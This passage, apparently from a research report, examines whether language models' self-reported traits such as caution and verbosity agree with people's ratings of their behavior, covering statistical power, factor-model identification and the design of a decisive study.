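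Contreras suggests that training treats caution as a virtue, so models describe themselves as careful regardless of how they behave. But self-reported guardedness ranged from 2.77 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 4.67 for Gemini 3.1 Flash on a scale from 1 to 5, so the models don't all describe themselves the same way. The deference scores fit the idea better, because all 25 models scored below 2. But a model that agreed with every statement would also get the lowest possible deference score, so this result is ambiguous too.

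Meyer and colleagues doubt that training explains the response bias they measured, but training could still have other effects that make models' self-descriptions differ from their behavior.

A direct test of that requires models with the same base model but different post-training. Hung included such a pair, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3, but neither remained in the main analysis. The study also had no behavioral task, so the pair could only have shown whether post-training changed stated preferences.

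### Perhaps the measures are too weak

Language models' self-reports might be about as accurate as people's, but unreliable measures and small samples could hide this. Zou and colleagues had one user per chatbot, and many of Meyer and colleagues' tasks gave barely consistent measurements. In Contreras's study, self-reported verbosity correlated with people's ratings at 0.71 after correction for noise. When Contreras analyzed each prompt separately, the correlation for verbosity averaged 0.22 and was positive for 13 of the 20 prompts. That pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, although all the prompts used the same 25 models.

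More reliable measures could reveal agreement on particular traits, but Contreras's data suggest they would probably not raise the average correlation to the human level. The upper confidence limit for that average is 0.18. Unreliability in people's ratings would typically shrink a correlation to about 66% of its true size, so the corrected limit is roughly 0.18 / 0.66, or 0.27. This is still below the correlation of 0.35 between people's self-ratings and a single observer's ratings, which has not been corrected.

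The correction assumes that people rated the right behavior. More raters wouldn't help if 20 prompts gave a trait too few chances to appear, as may have happened with guardedness.

### How many models a study needs

A correlation based on few models is uncertain even when the scores are perfectly reliable. Fisher's method converts a correlation r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n independent respondents. With 25 models and a correlation of 0.40, z is 0.42 and its standard error is 0.21. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back to correlations gives a 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.69.

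| Independent models | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.40 |
|---|---|
| 17 | −0.10 to 0.74 |
| 25 | 0.01 to 0.69 |
| 50 | 0.14 to 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.22 to 0.55 |
| 240 | 0.29 to 0.50 |

The first row is relevant because Contreras's 25 models come from 17 developers, so they probably amount to between 17 and 25 independent cases. A sample of 25 could also miss agreement as strong as that found in people, because a true correlation of 0.35 could produce an observed value anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.65.

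Testing discriminant validity takes even more models, because it requires comparing correlations. Suppose self-reported caution correlates at 0.40 with rated caution and 0.20 with rated agreeableness, and the two ratings correlate at 0.30. A study would need about 240 independent models for an 80% chance of showing that 0.40 is reliably larger than 0.20. Zierahn and colleagues tested 244 models, but these came from only 49 families. There may not yet be enough independently trained models to settle close comparisons.

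Estimates from very small samples can be too imprecise to support a conclusion. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested models on safety benchmarks while varying the scaffold, the software and instructions around the model. It estimated how well the differences between five models would generalize, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, which is consistent with anything from a nearly useless ranking of the models to a quite dependable one. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raised the estimate to 0.58, and including the data the study had excluded lowered it to 0.

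### Estimating trait and method factors

Campbell and Fiske's criteria compare correlations but don't measure how much of each score comes from the trait. Researchers can try to estimate this with a confirmatory factor model, which treats every score as a weighted sum of a trait factor, a method factor and error. Fitting the model means finding the weights that best reproduce the observed correlations. Each score can have its own weights, unlike in the basic algebra at the start of the report.

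The difficulty is that different weights can fit equally well. Suppose that two methods give a same-trait correlation of 0.50, a different-trait, cross-method correlation of 0.20, and a different-trait, same-method correlation of 0.40. With equal weights, both of these solutions fit exactly:

| | Methods overlap | Traits overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from the trait (a²) | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Variance from the method (b²) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
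| Correlation between traits (ρ) | 0 | 0.40 |
| Correlation between methods (μ) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Implied reliability (a² + b²) | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Statisticians call a model unidentified when different solutions fit the data equally well. Here the solutions imply the same reliability, so measuring it wouldn't help choose between them, and neither would testing more language models. Real weights are never exactly equal, so there is usually a single best solution in principle. But if they are nearly equal, that solution depends on tiny differences between correlations, and the software often fails to find it or returns impossible values such as a negative variance.

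The full statistical model usually needs at least three traits and three methods. Those give nine scores with 45 variances and covariances, which are used to estimate 33 unknowns. Under a common rule of thumb of five respondents per unknown, this would require 165 language models. With Contreras's five traits and three methods (self-report, people and judges), the full statistical model would have 58 unknowns, more than twice the number of language models tested.

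The confirmatory analysis Contreras ran had trait factors but no method factors. It fit poorly, partly because it included so many statements. Keeping only the six best statements per trait raised the comparative fit index from 0.53 to 0.81, still below the planned threshold of 0.90. Because the analysis covered only self-reports, even a perfect fit would have shown only that they grouped by trait as expected, not that they matched observed traits.

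Simpler models avoid the problem by making an assumption. One replaces the method factors with correlated errors among scores from the same method. It usually reaches a solution, but it assumes that the methods are unrelated, which is hard to defend for self-reports and LLM judges because they may share a standard learned in training. In the example above, this model would put the trait's share at 0.50 even if the true share were 0.30.

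Another statistical model makes one method the reference and defines the trait as whatever that method measures reliably. If people's ratings of behavior are the reference, the self-report factor captures the part of the language models' self-descriptions that those ratings can't predict. This is closer to what a user wants to know. It still depends on good ratings, so the choice of prompts and raters matters more than the choice of statistical model.

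### A study that could separate the explanations

A decisive study would test default models from as many independent families as possible, including several groups of models that share a base model but had different post-training. It would measure at least three narrow traits, such as caution, verbosity and willingness to disagree, using self-reports, people's ratings of ordinary conversations, and scored tasks for each trait. Each measurement would use a separate conversation so that the questions couldn't influence the behavior.

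Half of the self-report items would come from human questionnaires and half would describe model behavior, with equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items in each half. Meyer and colleagues suggest that reversing the answer scale on half of the items is an easier way to expose response bias, but nobody has tested whether this works for language models. The tasks would need the same balance, with the cautious option sometimes first and sometimes last.

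People would rate each model on two sets of prompts about different subjects, for example medicine and programming. There should be enough prompts and raters that adding more hardly changes the models' average scores. The four explanations then predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Models have no broad traits | A model's caution in medicine doesn't predict its caution in programming, even with many prompts on each |
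| Human questionnaires don't fit | Behavior is consistent across subjects, and items about model behavior predict it much better than human items do |
| Training shapes self-description separately | Behavior is consistent, neither kind of item predicts it, and different post-training changes self-reports without matching changes in behavior |
| The measures are too weak | Agreement between self-reports and behavior rises steadily as prompts and raters are added |

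The same models should also answer and act under explicit personas at several trait levels, as a check on the measures. If raters can't distinguish a model told to be reckless from the same model told to be cautious, either the prompt hasn't changed its behavior or the ratings can't detect the change. A low correlation between self-reported and observed traits across default models would then be little evidence that the two disagree. Testing personas and default models with the same instruments would also show how much of the difference between earlier studies came from their prompts.

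For the persona condition, Zhang and colleagues suggest having a separate model fill in the questionnaire from the same persona description. Any agreement between its answers and the first model's behavior would have to come from the description or from tendencies the two models share. Default models have no description to pass on, so this check can't be used for them, and comparisons between the two conditions have to rely on human ratings and on tasks that need no rater.
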